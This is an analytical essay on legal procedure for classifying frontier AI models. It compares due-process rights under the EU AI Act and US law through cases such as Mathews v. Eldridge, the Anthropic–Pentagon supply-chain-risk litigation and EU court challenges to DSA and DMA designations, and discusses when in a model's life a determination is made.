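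If the Commission proposed to designate the invented hacking model, its developer could ask for the test records and the reasoning on each Annex XIII criterion. Evidence for the comparison with the most advanced models would be harder to get, because the best of it may be competitors' unpublished results. In competition cases, the Commission sometimes lets a company's outside lawyers and economists read such material in a secure data room if they agree not to pass it to their client. The same arrangement could work here, although the developer would need outside engineers as well as lawyers.

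The rights to notice, reasons and a hearing apply to decisions, but a model above the compute threshold enters the stricter class without a decision. Its developer's first real chance to be heard is the argument it submits with its notification. A developer that later goes to court over the lack of a hearing must usually show that a proper hearing might have changed the outcome.

### What American law requires

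The United States has no general equivalent of Article 41. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how federal agencies make decisions, requires a trial-like hearing only if another statute calls for one. For most other individual decisions, it requires very little of the agency beforehand. Its main protection comes after the decision, when a court can set it aside if it is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's powers or was made without following a required procedure.

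A court will review only final agency action, meaning a decision that the agency has finished making and that has legal consequences. The NSA director's finding that a model is a covered frontier model has almost no legal consequences, so a court might refuse to hear a challenge. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the government has to share its assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The executive order creates no enforceable rights, but it can't remove constitutional ones.

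The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone, including a company, of liberty or property without due process of law. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, the Pentagon had put Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, on a public list of "Chinese military companies". Judge Garcia (2026) wrote for the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, that a company can invoke the right to due process by showing that a designation damaged its reputation and took away a legal right, such as the right to be considered for government contracts. The Pentagon should therefore have told Hesai about the proposed listing, given it the unclassified evidence and let it reply, at least in writing, before deciding.

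The Pentagon argued that advance notice would let companies hide their ties to foreign governments. The court wanted a specific explanation of how Hesai would hide such ties, since it was publicly traded and already knew it was under suspicion.

A covered frontier designation would probably not trigger the same right, because it takes no legal right away from the developer. That could change if a rule automatically imposed export controls on designated models, because the developer would then suffer a legal loss. Wilson Sonsini considers a designated model a strong candidate for such controls.

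### Mathews v. Eldridge, applied to a designation

Once a protected right is at stake, American courts use the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure the government must provide. Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his medical reports and written answers, and he argued that they should have held a hearing first. The Supreme Court disagreed. It weighed Eldridge's interest in the payments, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of more hearings. Officials could judge the medical evidence largely on paper, and Eldridge could still get a full hearing afterwards.

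Suppose Congress lets the commerce secretary block any model that takes over a standard test network in at least half of its attempts. Government evaluators find that the hypothetical hacking model succeeds in eight of ten attempts. The secretary blocks it the same afternoon, a week before launch.

The developer has a substantial interest in selling its model. If it expected to earn $30 million a month, a three-month block would cost it $90 million, and it might also lose its lead over competitors. A large company could survive this more easily than a start-up with one product.

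The risk of a mistake depends on what the evaluators missed. They might have left a file of passwords on the network, which the model used in five of its eight successes, leaving only three successes in ten attempts without that help. Engineers who know the model could find this in the logs within days, so sharing the logs and accepting a written reply would be a very valuable safeguard. An oral hearing would add less, because the dispute is about records, as Eldridge's was. A hearing would be more useful if specialists disagreed over whether a model's advice had helped a novice in a laboratory.

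The government has a strong interest in preventing a dangerous release, but little interest in denying the developer a reply while the developer agrees to hold the model back. Waiting ten working days would take up some of the evaluators' time and do the public almost no harm. If the model were already on sale, a court would be more willing to let the secretary act before hearing from the developer. For the unreleased model, it would probably require notice, the logs and a chance to reply in writing before a final block, but not a trial.

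### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Two courts decided in 2026 how much notice the Pentagon owed Anthropic before designating it a supply-chain risk. The dispute was about contract terms, because Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The designation did not rest on a capability threshold. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The litigation is still the best available evidence of how American courts treat an AI developer that objects to a designation.

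Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced the designation on social media on Friday 27 February. Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic, produced a four-page risk assessment on the next business day, although the department's regulations gave that job to a different official. The formal designation came a day later, and Anthropic received it by email on 4 March.

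The Pentagon relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation in March and ruled for the company on 27 August. She applied the *Mathews* test and found that a chance to reply would have been valuable. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that the company can't access or change a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before deployment. Lin concluded that Anthropic could easily have cleared up this misunderstanding.

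On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

| Question | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| What does the statute cover? | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation of a product by any person, whatever the motive |
| Could the hearing come after the designation? | No, because the Pentagon had shown no urgency | Yes, because the Pentagon needed to move quickly |
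| Did the lack of earlier notice matter? | Yes, because it might have affected the decision | No, because Anthropic replied later and failed to change the outcome |
| Result | The court set the designation aside | The designation stands |

The courts also drew different conclusions from the same technology. The majority in Washington accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that Anthropic had no remote "kill switch", but pointed out that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute covered deceptive and subversive acts, not a supplier's open enforcement of its contract. Thayer (2026) objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

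The D.C. Circuit's reasoning on notice should worry developers more than its reading of the statute. If a reply after the decision makes up for the lack of one before it, an agency loses little by deciding first. But officials who have publicly committed to a decision are less likely to change their minds. Five weeks earlier, in Hesai's case, another panel of the same court refused to treat the lack of a hearing as harmless because it could not know what difference a reply would have made. Anthropic's case differs because, by the time the court ruled, the company had sent its reply and Hegseth had rejected it.

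On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The September decision remains the latest ruling.

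### Contesting secret evidence

The Pentagon filed its whole record in the California case publicly, so it could hardly argue that secrecy had prevented it from notifying Anthropic. The government could more plausibly make that argument against a developer challenging a classified capability benchmark.

The leading American case is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four companies developing wind farms in Oregon, in or near airspace that the US Navy used. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviewed the purchase, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the government should have told Ralls what action it planned, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The government did not have to disclose classified material.

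This rule helps little if the government classifies everything important. In a 2010 case about an Iranian opposition group, the D.C. Circuit said it had never decided whether a designation could depend critically on classified evidence that the other side hadn't seen. A different appeals court ruled in 2012 that the government should have considered ways to partly inform an Islamic charity of the evidence against it, such as an unclassified summary or access for a lawyer with a security clearance.

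The EU's Court of Justice went further in two judgments about Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. The EU had frozen his assets after a United Nations committee put him on a list of people linked to al-Qaeda. In 2008 the Court annulled the freeze as it applied to him, because the EU had neither disclosed the evidence against him nor heard his side. The EU then gave him a short summary of the UN's reasons and kept the freeze.

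In 2013 the Court ruled for Kadi again. It held that the authority must substantiate at least one reason sufficient to support the listing, and that Kadi did not have to disprove the allegations. If security prevents the authority from showing evidence to the listed person, the judges can examine it and decide whether the secrecy is justified. If the authority won't show it to the judges either, they must decide the case without it.

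If an American agency blocked a model for passing a classified hacking benchmark, the developer might learn under *Ralls* only that the model had passed. The developer could send its own test results but could not discover that the evaluators had tested the wrong version. Under the *Kadi* approach, judges could see the benchmark, the threshold and the results, and the developer would normally get at least a summary. But judges without technical staff might not notice a badly configured test.

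The agency could avoid much of this difficulty by keeping the tasks and the threshold secret while disclosing how it ran the test. The developer would learn the model version, the tools, the token budget, the number of attempts and which safeguards were on. These details would do little to help it cheat. Engineers with security clearance could inspect the logs. Large developers can probably supply them, but a start-up might struggle to. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months of vetting.

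### MetLife and findings about predicted harm

An authority can hear a developer properly and still give poor reasons for its decision. *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016) shows what may happen when those reasons are about harm that has not occurred.

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators chaired by the treasury secretary. The Council can place a financial company that isn't a bank under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress could threaten the country's financial stability. Its 2012 guidance listed six categories to consider. Three were for judging how much damage a company's failure might do: its size, its links to other firms and the difficulty of replacing its services. The other three were for judging how vulnerable it was to failure: its borrowing, its ready cash and its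 existing supervision.

In July 2013, the Council told MetLife, a large life insurer, that the company was under review. MetLife submitted more than 21,000 pages of material. In September 2014, the Council proposed designating the company. It held a hearing in November and voted nine to one in December to designate it. The member appointed for his insurance expertise cast the vote against.

MetLife sued, and Judge Rosemary Collyer rescinded the designation on 30 March 2016. She agreed with the Council that MetLife was the kind of company the statute covered, but found serious faults in the Council's reasoning. The Council had said in its guidance that it would assess how vulnerable a company was to distress, but instead it assumed that MetLife was in distress and did not admit that it had changed its approach. It also described how MetLife's failure could spread to other firms, but did not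 estimate their losses or establish that these would seriously damage the economy.

The Council had also refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The statute required it to weigh any risk-related factors it considered appropriate. Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision that held that an agency deciding whether regulation is "appropriate" must normally consider the cost of regulating.

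The government appealed, but after the change of administration both sides dropped the case in January 2018, so no higher court ruled on Collyer's reasoning. By the end of that year, the Council had also released the three other companies it had designated under the same power. In 2019 it adopted guidance requiring it to assess the likelihood of distress and compare the benefits of designation with the costs. It removed both requirements in 2023, under President Biden.

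An AI authority that justifies a finding by predicting harm could face the same objections. The SAFE AI draft's test of "unacceptable danger" requires a prediction about attackers, defenders and safeguards, and a developer would ask how likely the danger was and how the secretary had estimated it. Lawmakers can avoid much of this argument by making capability itself the trigger. A test can help show whether a model can take over a particular network now, and Congress or the EU's legislators would already have judged that capability dangerous enough to justify the duty.

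The Council's defenders also had a good argument that demanding a probability may defeat the purpose of designation, which is to prepare for a collapse that nobody can reliably predict. Estimates of AI risk are at least as unreliable. A court can reasonably ask an authority to explain how a capability would lead to harm and why the harm would be serious, but demanding a precise probability would leave the authority unable to act on the most unusual dangers. An authority should also be careful about what it promises in its guidance, because a developer can use any unexplained departure against it.

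### How closely courts examine technical findings

American judges usually leave technical facts to the agency. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court told them to defer most when an agency makes predictions within its special expertise, at the frontiers of science. The Pentagon used this argument against Anthropic. Lin replied that even the greatest deference couldn't justify upholding a designation when the department had no articulable basis to suspect sabotage.

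Judges can ask technical questions even when they defer. Ahead of its hearing in Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit asked both sides whether and how the company could affect its models before or after delivering them.

For forty years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) requires them to decide for themselves what the statute means, although they still defer to agencies on facts, and Congress can still authorise an agency to define a term.

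A capability trigger can mix questions of fact and law. Whether GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's network is a question of fact, but if a statute used the word "hardened", whether the network fit that description would be partly a question of law. A judge who knows little about computer security might have to decide it. Lawmakers who want experts to settle the word's meaning should expressly give the agency that power.

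The EU's courts also allow the Commission some discretion in complex technical assessments. The Court of Justice explained the limits of that discretion in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), which concerned a merger the Commission had blocked because of its predicted effects. Judges must check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, that it includes everything relevant, and that it supports the conclusion. They could therefore annul a designation based on a benchmark whose answers had leaked into the training data, without deciding how capable the model was.

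### The risk of delay

Strong procedural rights can also help a rich developer delay a designation. The Council took 17 months to designate MetLife after its first notice, and the company escaped the designation 15 months later. An AI authority that moved at the Council's pace could designate a model several generations out of date. A developer could also overwhelm a small office with documents. If it sent the Commission's 36-person unit as many pages as MetLife sent the Council, each official would have more than 580 pages to read.

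A lawsuit delays a developer's duty only if the duty is suspended until the case ends. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while it considered the challenge, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court refused even though it accepted that some of the company's financial losses would be irreparable, according to the text of the order in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). A developer that wins only on procedural grounds may also remain bound. The same court sent Hesai's listing back to the Pentagon without cancelling it, so the company stayed on the list while the Pentagon gave it the hearing it had not received.

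Lawmakers can therefore grant an early hearing without causing years of delay. They could allow one written reply within ten working days, limit its length, and make the developer's duties apply as soon as the authority decides. The 17 months in MetLife's case were spent on repeated submissions and meetings, which shouldn't be needed to decide what one version of a model can do.

The rights to notice, reasons and a hearing mostly protect developers. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), American courts generally won't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, so a member of the public would struggle to sue over a dangerous model that an agency had declined to act against. Officials who expect to be sued whenever they designate a model, but never when they don't, have a reason to avoid designating models in doubtful cases. Requiring them to publish their reasons for not designating a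 model that their own testers had flagged would weaken that incentive.

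## Court challenges to EU designations of platforms and gatekeepers

No court has yet ruled on a classification under the AI Act, but companies have been challenging designations under two older EU laws since 2023. Both laws set a numerical threshold, require companies to report their own numbers and leave the designation to the Commission.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with illegal content and other harms online. The Commission designates a platform or search engine as "very large" if at least 45 million people in the EU, about a tenth of the population, use it each month. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) deals with "gatekeepers", companies that other businesses depend on to reach their customers. A company that meets the DMA's thresholds is presumed to be a gatekeeper but can try to rebut that presumption, as a company can under the AI Act's compute threshold. The DSA allows no rebuttal,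 so a company can only dispute the user count or challenge the law itself.

These cases go first to the General Court in Luxembourg. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

### ByteDance and the gatekeeper presumption

To be a gatekeeper, a company must meet three requirements, each of which is presumed met if the company reaches a numerical threshold. In *Bytedance v Commission* (2024), the General Court of the European Union noted that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, did not dispute that it had reached the thresholds.

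| Requirement | The law presumes it if | ByteDance's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover reached €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or market value reached €75 billion in the last year; the service operates in at least three member states | Turnover below the threshold, market value above it; TikTok operates in every member state |
| Important gateway between businesses and customers | The service had 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the last year | 125 million users and more than 10,000 business users |
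| Entrenched and durable position | The service reached both user thresholds in each of the last three years | Yes, from 2020 to 2022 |

ByteDance notified the Commission on 3 July 2023 and attached its rebuttal. The Commission sent its preliminary views on 26 July, ByteDance replied a week later, and the Commission designated it a gatekeeper on 5 September. The DMA gives the Commission 45 working days to decide, whereas the AI Act sets no deadline.

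ByteDance first argued that it had little impact in Europe, because its EU revenue was low and most of its market value came from China. It was the only gatekeeper that missed the revenue threshold, according to Macfarlanes' *First DMA ruling EU court upholds ByteDance's gatekeeper designation*. The General Court held that low revenue alone could not rebut the presumption of impact. Otherwise a company would have to meet both financial thresholds, when the law requires only one. But the court rejected the Commission's view that the revenue was irrelevant, since it might still count in combination with other arguments.

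ByteDance also argued that many TikTok users had accounts on other networks, that Facebook and Instagram were bigger, and that rivals had successfully copied its short videos. The court replied that TikTok had quickly grown to half the size of Facebook and Instagram and had kept growing after the copies appeared (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Digital Markets Act*, 2024). The Commission had made some errors, but none changed the result.

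The parties also disagreed about how strong a rebuttal must be. ByteDance argued that "doubts" should be enough to make the Commission open a market investigation, a longer inquiry into whether the company is a gatekeeper. The DMA requires arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question, which the court interpreted as a "high degree of plausibility". The arguments don't have to disprove the presumption conclusively, and they don't have to consist of figures as long as they relate directly to the thresholds.

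ByteDance has appealed. On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Biondi, who gives the Court of Justice a non-binding opinion before it rules, proposed dismissing the appeal on the points the Court had asked him to examine. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, reports that Biondi wants a company's arguments to be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". If they are, Biondi thinks the Commission must open an investigation, although the law says only that it "may".

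Schrepel objects that this reverses ordinary competition law, in which the authority bears the burden of proof and a company can introduce new evidence in court. He searched 1,061 judgments for the phrase "high degree of plausibility" and found it only in the ByteDance ruling. He accepts that the legislators designed the DMA this way, so he objects more to the law than to Biondi's reading of it.

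AI developers can expect a similar argument about the standard of proof, but not necessarily the same answer, because the General Court relied on the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly", and only "exceptionally" appears in the AI Act's rebuttal rule. Biondi also thinks that a company must submit all its rebuttal evidence with its notification, which would be harsh on a developer that has only forecasts to submit.

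### Rebuttals that succeeded

Some companies have persuaded the Commission not to designate their services without going to court. In September 2023 it accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were not important gateways, even though all three met the thresholds. It also opened market investigations into Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and Microsoft Advertising, and decided in February 2024 not to designate them.

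Opera, a Norwegian browser maker, then challenged the Commission's decision not to label Microsoft Edge a gatekeeper. It argued that Windows users had to go through Edge to download any other browser (Stanciuc, 2026, *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper*). On 2 September 2026, the General Court upheld the decision. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Microsoft Edge* reports that the judges let the Commission rely on Edge's low usage compared with other browsers.

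Edge comes with Windows, which may explain how it met the user threshold while remaining a minor browser. TikTok had also pointed to bigger rivals, but it was half their size and growing fast. A rebuttal seems to work when the number clearly overstates what it is meant to measure. The closest AI equivalent is a model that was trained with a huge amount of computation but performs far worse than the leading models.

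Opera's case also shows that an EU court may review a decision not to designate, which American courts rarely do. InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-357/24 (Opera Norway v Commission)* (2026) includes among the issues whether the decision affected Opera individually, as the law requires of someone challenging a decision about another company. The court went on to consider Opera's arguments. An AI company might therefore be able to sue if the Commission wrongly accepted a rival's rebuttal. A member of the public worried about a dangerous model would find it much harder to show that the decision affected them individually.

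### iPadOS, designated below the thresholds

The Commission can also designate a service that misses the thresholds. It did so in April 2024 for iPadOS, the operating system of Apple's tablets, after an investigation of almost eight months. The Commission found that iPadOS had eleven times as many business users as the threshold required, and that its number of ordinary users was just short of the threshold and likely to rise. It also found that both groups would struggle to leave, tablet owners because Apple's other products discouraged switching, and app developers because they would lose too many attractive customers.

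The iPadOS designation is the nearest precedent for designating a model under the AI Act's Annex XIII criteria, where the Commission also has no presumption to rely on. iPadOS was a fairly easy case because it was far above one threshold and almost at the other. The hypothetical hacking model would be harder because it is close to neither its compute threshold nor its user threshold.

### Counting Zalando's users

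Zalando, a German fashion retailer, disputed who counts as a user. It sells its own stock and also lets other companies sell through its Partner Programme. Only the partner sales make it an online platform under the DSA. The Commission designated it a very large online platform in April 2023 based on a figure of more than 83 million users, above the threshold of 45 million, according to PPC Land's *Court upholds Zalando very large online platform status*. Zalando said that only customers who bought from partners should count, which it calculated at about 30 million, according to heise online's *Classification as VLOP*.

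The General Court ruled for the Commission and against Zalando on 3 September 2025. Law Society Gazette's *Court dismisses Zalando's EU challenge* explains that Zalando could not tell which visitors had been exposed to the partners' products, so the Commission could treat all of them as exposed. The test was whether visitors were exposed to the products, since even a visitor who buys nothing can see an illegal one.

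The same reasoning could apply to missing records at an AI company. A developer might report that its model failed a hacking test, but have logs that don't show whether the model tried the task or refused it. The Commission could reasonably count the unclear attempts against the developer, because only the developer could have kept better records. However, a missing log doesn't prove that a model can hack anything, whereas all of the 83 million people in Zalando's figure had at least visited the site.

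### Amazon's attack on the threshold itself

Amazon challenged the DSA's criteria for very large platforms rather than the count of its users. It argued that the criteria were unlawful because they covered marketplaces like its own and infringed several of its fundamental rights, including its freedom to conduct a business. The General Court dismissed the case on 19 November 2025. According to BEUC (2025), a European consumer organisation that supported the Commission in court, the court accepted that the DSA's duties could interfere with Amazon's rights but found the interference justified. The court reasoned that marketplaces this large can pose systemic risks by spreading illegal content or undermining consumer protection, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon may remain subject to additional EU regulations, EU Court rules* (2025).

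A developer could bring a similar case against the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. The Commission's position would be stronger than it was against Amazon in one respect, because the developer can rebut the presumption and Amazon could not. But user numbers directly measure how many people a platform's failings can reach, while training compute is only a proxy for capability. A court might therefore be less willing to uphold a compute threshold that the Commission had left unchanged for years.

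### A counting method in the wrong legal form

Meta and TikTok won a case about the Commission's supervisory fees on 10 September 2025, a week after Zalando lost its case. The Commission charges very large platforms an annual fee for supervising them, and the fee depends partly on how many users each one has. In November 2023 it set the fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok using a common method of estimating user numbers. The companies won because the Commission had set out this method only in the fee decisions, while the DSA required a delegated act, which the European Parliament and the Council can block.

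The General Court called the method "an essential and indispensable element" of the fee and annulled the decisions, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU court annuls decision on DSA fees*. The court found nothing wrong with the duty to pay. According to eucrim, a journal on European law, it kept the effects of the decisions in place for up to 12 months after its judgment became final, to give the Commission time to adopt the method properly. Without an appeal, that period would have ended around 20 November 2026.

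When Zalando's case was heard in March 2025, the Commission had not publicly explained how it counted users, Euronews reported (Kroet, 2025). The court still upheld Zalando's designation, but it annulled the fee decisions. The outcomes differed mainly because of what the DSA says about fees, but the difference also makes practical sense. A fee based on user numbers requires a precise count, while for a designation the Commission only has to show that the number is above 45 million.

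Capability findings look more like the DSA fees. If the AI Office ranked models with a weighted set of benchmarks, as Hobbhahn and colleagues propose, the choice of weights and reference model could determine which developers were in the class. A developer included this way could argue that the Commission should have set the weights and reference model in a delegated act, since Article 51 provides for such acts to supplement the benchmarks. The developer might lose, because the AI Act is less explicit on this than the DSA is on fees.

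Using delegated acts for every change would be slow. The objection period can last six months, and Hobbhahn and colleagues would keep each version of their scheme for only six months, so a new version could be due for replacement on the day it took effect. The Commission could avoid this by adopting the general method in a delegated act that lets it update the test questions and the reference model by a simpler procedure.

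### What counts as one service, and on what date

Apple and Meta disputed how the Commission had divided up their products, each seeking to reduce what the DMA covered. Apple runs five app stores for its different devices and wanted them treated as separate services, not as one. Meta wanted its services combined. It accepted the designation of Facebook but argued that Messenger and Marketplace, its classified-advertising service, were not gateways in their own right (Bellissens, 2026, *General Court partially annuls Meta’s designation as a gatekeeper under the DMA*).

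Apple lost its challenge on 8 July 2026. Law Society Gazette's *EU court dismisses Apple core-service challenge* reports that the General Court agreed the stores were a single service. The court refused to consider whether some of the gatekeeper duties were lawful, because the article containing them was not the legal basis for the designation. An AI developer that thinks the AI Act's safety duties are excessive would probably have the same problem. It could contest its classification now, but might have to wait until the Commission enforced a duty before contesting that duty.

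Apple also asked the court to overturn the Commission's finding that iMessage was a "core platform service", the type of service the DMA can regulate. The Commission had then decided not to designate iMessage, and the judges held that Apple could not challenge the finding. A developer probably could not challenge a qualified alert from the EU's scientific panel either, since an alert imposes no duties.

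On 3 June 2026, the General Court upheld the designation of Meta's Messenger but annulled that of Marketplace. PwC's *Digital Markets Act* gives two reasons for the annulment. The Commission had relied only on data from the previous three years and ignored changes made at the end of July 2023, about five weeks before its decision. It had also failed to explain its classification well enough for Meta to understand it or for judges to review it.

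Officials could easily repeat the first of these errors with AI. If they test a model in May and the developer changes it in June, a July designation that relies on the May results could fail for the same reason. The Commission would need to repeat at least the most important tests or explain why the changes didn't matter. The DMA's data requirements cover three full years, which gives a service a settled history, but a new AI model may have existed for only a few weeks.

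The ruling had little practical effect for Meta. The Commission had already removed Marketplace from its list in April 2025, because the number of business users had fallen below the threshold, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission expects “limited” impact following cancellation of Meta’s designation* (2026). Marketplace had by then been on the list for 19 months, and the ruling that it should not have been listed came 14 months later.

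### How long the cases took

Except for the fee cases, the times below run from the designation to the General Court's judgment, rounded to the nearest month. For Edge, the time runs from the decision not to designate it.

| Case | Decision | Judgment | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance (TikTok) | September 2023 | July 2024 | 10 months | Designation upheld |
| Zalando | April 2023 | September 2025 | 28 months | Designation upheld |
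| Meta and TikTok (fees) | November 2023 | September 2025 | 22 months | Fee decisions annulled |
| Amazon | April 2023 | November 2025 | 31 months | Designation upheld |
| Meta (Messenger and Marketplace) | September 2023 | June 2026 | 33 months | Messenger upheld, Marketplace annulled |
| Apple (App Store and iOS) | September 2023 | July 2026 | 34 months | Designation upheld |
| Opera (Edge) | February 2024 | September 2026 | 31 months | Refusal to designate upheld |
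| Stripchat | December 2023 | October 2026 | 34 months | Designation upheld |

ByteDance's case was quick because the company asked for an expedited procedure, for which it shortened its application and dropped some of its arguments. But the appeal has since taken up the time this saved. Biondi gave his opinion more than three years after the designation.

*Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) listed Zalando's and Amazon's appeals as pending on 18 October 2026. The Commission won Amazon's case but has also appealed, perhaps because the General Court rejected its argument that the case was inadmissible. The pornography sites Pornhub, XNXX and XVideos are still waiting for their first judgments.

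Meta said after the judgment in its case that it would consider its options on Messenger, according to Channels Television's *EU Court Hands Meta Partial Win Over Tech Rules* (2026). A company has two months and ten days to appeal after it receives a judgment, so Meta's deadline passed in mid-August and Apple's in mid-September. It is unclear whether either company appealed.

Stripchat, another pornography site, continued its case after the Commission dropped the site's designation. According to InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026), the General Court found that the company still had an interest in a ruling. That finding would matter to an AI developer, because its model would almost certainly be obsolete before a judgment. OpenAI, at its recent pace, could release seven successors to a model during a case as long as Amazon's.

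Because court challenges take years, the Commission's first decision would in practice be the only one that mattered for most models. The EU courts have mostly refused requests to suspend a company's duties during a case, so a wrongly designated developer would have to comply for years. If the Commission wrongly left a dangerous model out of the class, a successful challenge would come far too late to protect anyone.

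### Counting users and testing models

The courts have mostly backed the Commission, but the facts in these cases were easier for it than they would be in many disputes about AI. TikTok had almost three times as many users as the threshold required, and Zalando had nearly twice as many. Even where the parties disagreed about whom to count, they could describe a perfect count, and better records would bring their numbers closer together.

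Each improvement in testing may raise an AI model's score, with no obvious place to stop. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 30 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 in one setup than in another, and the gap was not a counting error that a judge could correct. If the law or the Commission had specified a setup, a court could decide which one was required. Otherwise, it would have to choose between experts, or defer to the Commission's choice and ask only whether the Commission had explained it.

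A platform's user numbers can also fall, as Marketplace's did, which removes the reason for its designation. A model keeps its abilities when people stop using it, so the platform cases don't help decide whether a model that has only fallen behind its rivals should leave the class.

In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA, alongside Reddit and Roblox as platforms. ChatGPT's designation was based on its number of users, so the Commission didn't need to test what the underlying model could do. But a threshold based on user numbers would not have covered Astra while OpenAI was still testing it internally, because the model had no public users then.

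The rulings are therefore most useful for models above the AI Act's compute threshold, where the Commission starts from a number and the developer must argue against it. They offer much less guidance on models below it. None of the judgments concerns a service that the Commission designated without a presumption, as it did iPadOS, so it may remain unclear how closely judges will examine the Commission's evidence until a developer contests an Annex XIII designation.

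## When in a model's life the determination is made

The Commission lost on Marketplace partly because its data predated a change to the service. AI models change far more often than a classified-advertising site, so the timing of a determination can matter as much as the evidence behind it. An early determination can prevent the most harm, but at that stage nobody knows much about what the model can do.

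| Moment | What can be known | Who knows it | What a finding can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned training | Intended compute, forecasts from smaller models | The developer | Any harm, because the model doesn't exist yet |
| During training | Compute used so far, scores of unfinished versions | The developer | Theft or misuse of the finished model |
| Before internal use | Test results for a nearly finished model | The developer and any evaluators it admits | Harm from the staff's use of the model |
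| Before release | Full test results, with safeguards on and off | The same people, and sometimes a government | Misuse by the public |
| After release | Incidents, outside tests, unexpected uses | Users and researchers as well | Further misuse, if the developer still controls the model |
| After modification by others | What the new version can do | The modifier, and perhaps nobody else | Further spread, if the modifier controls the new version |

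### Planning and training

In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission tells developers to estimate a model's compute before they start the large pre-training run, which gives the model its general abilities. If the estimate is above 10^25 operations, the developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, the developer must track the compute it has used and expects to use throughout the model's life.

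Developers can base the estimate on the model's architecture, as in the earlier rule of thumb for the hypothetical hacking model, or on their hardware. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice. Together, the chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days.

Recital 111 of the AI Act counts the computation used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data toward the threshold. A company might plan to use 9 × 10^24 operations and decide halfway through training to add another 2 × 10^24, which would take the total past the threshold. Under Article 52, in the European Commission's current text, the two-week notification period starts when "it becomes known" that the model will meet the condition. That would be the day of the decision, possibly weeks before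 the model passed the threshold.

Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that early notice is especially valuable for a model that the developer plans to release openly, because safety measures may be harder to apply after release. California's SB 53 also applies before a model crosses the threshold, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model with the intention of using more than 10^26 operations.

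Before training, a developer can forecast a model's capabilities from smaller models, but the forecast doesn't establish what the model will be able to do. It may predict a general benchmark score quite well and still miss a particular skill, such as hacking. Once training is under way, the developer can test saved versions of the model, but a model that fails a capability test in the fourth week may pass it in the eighth.

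Training also overlaps with use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites Anthropic's report that its staff used several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 during the later stages of training. A law that requires a determination "after training" could therefore fail to cover the model's first users.

### Before staff use the model

Developers often use a model for months before releasing it. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months. In February and March 2026, METR found that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones, according to Pistillo. Staff may use an unreleased model to write code or help build its successor, often with access to systems that no customer could reach.

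SB 53 explicitly covers this period by requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use. They must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose, but they don't need the state's permission to proceed. If staff started using a model just after one quarterly summary and the company released it two months later, the public would have the model a month before the state received the next summary.

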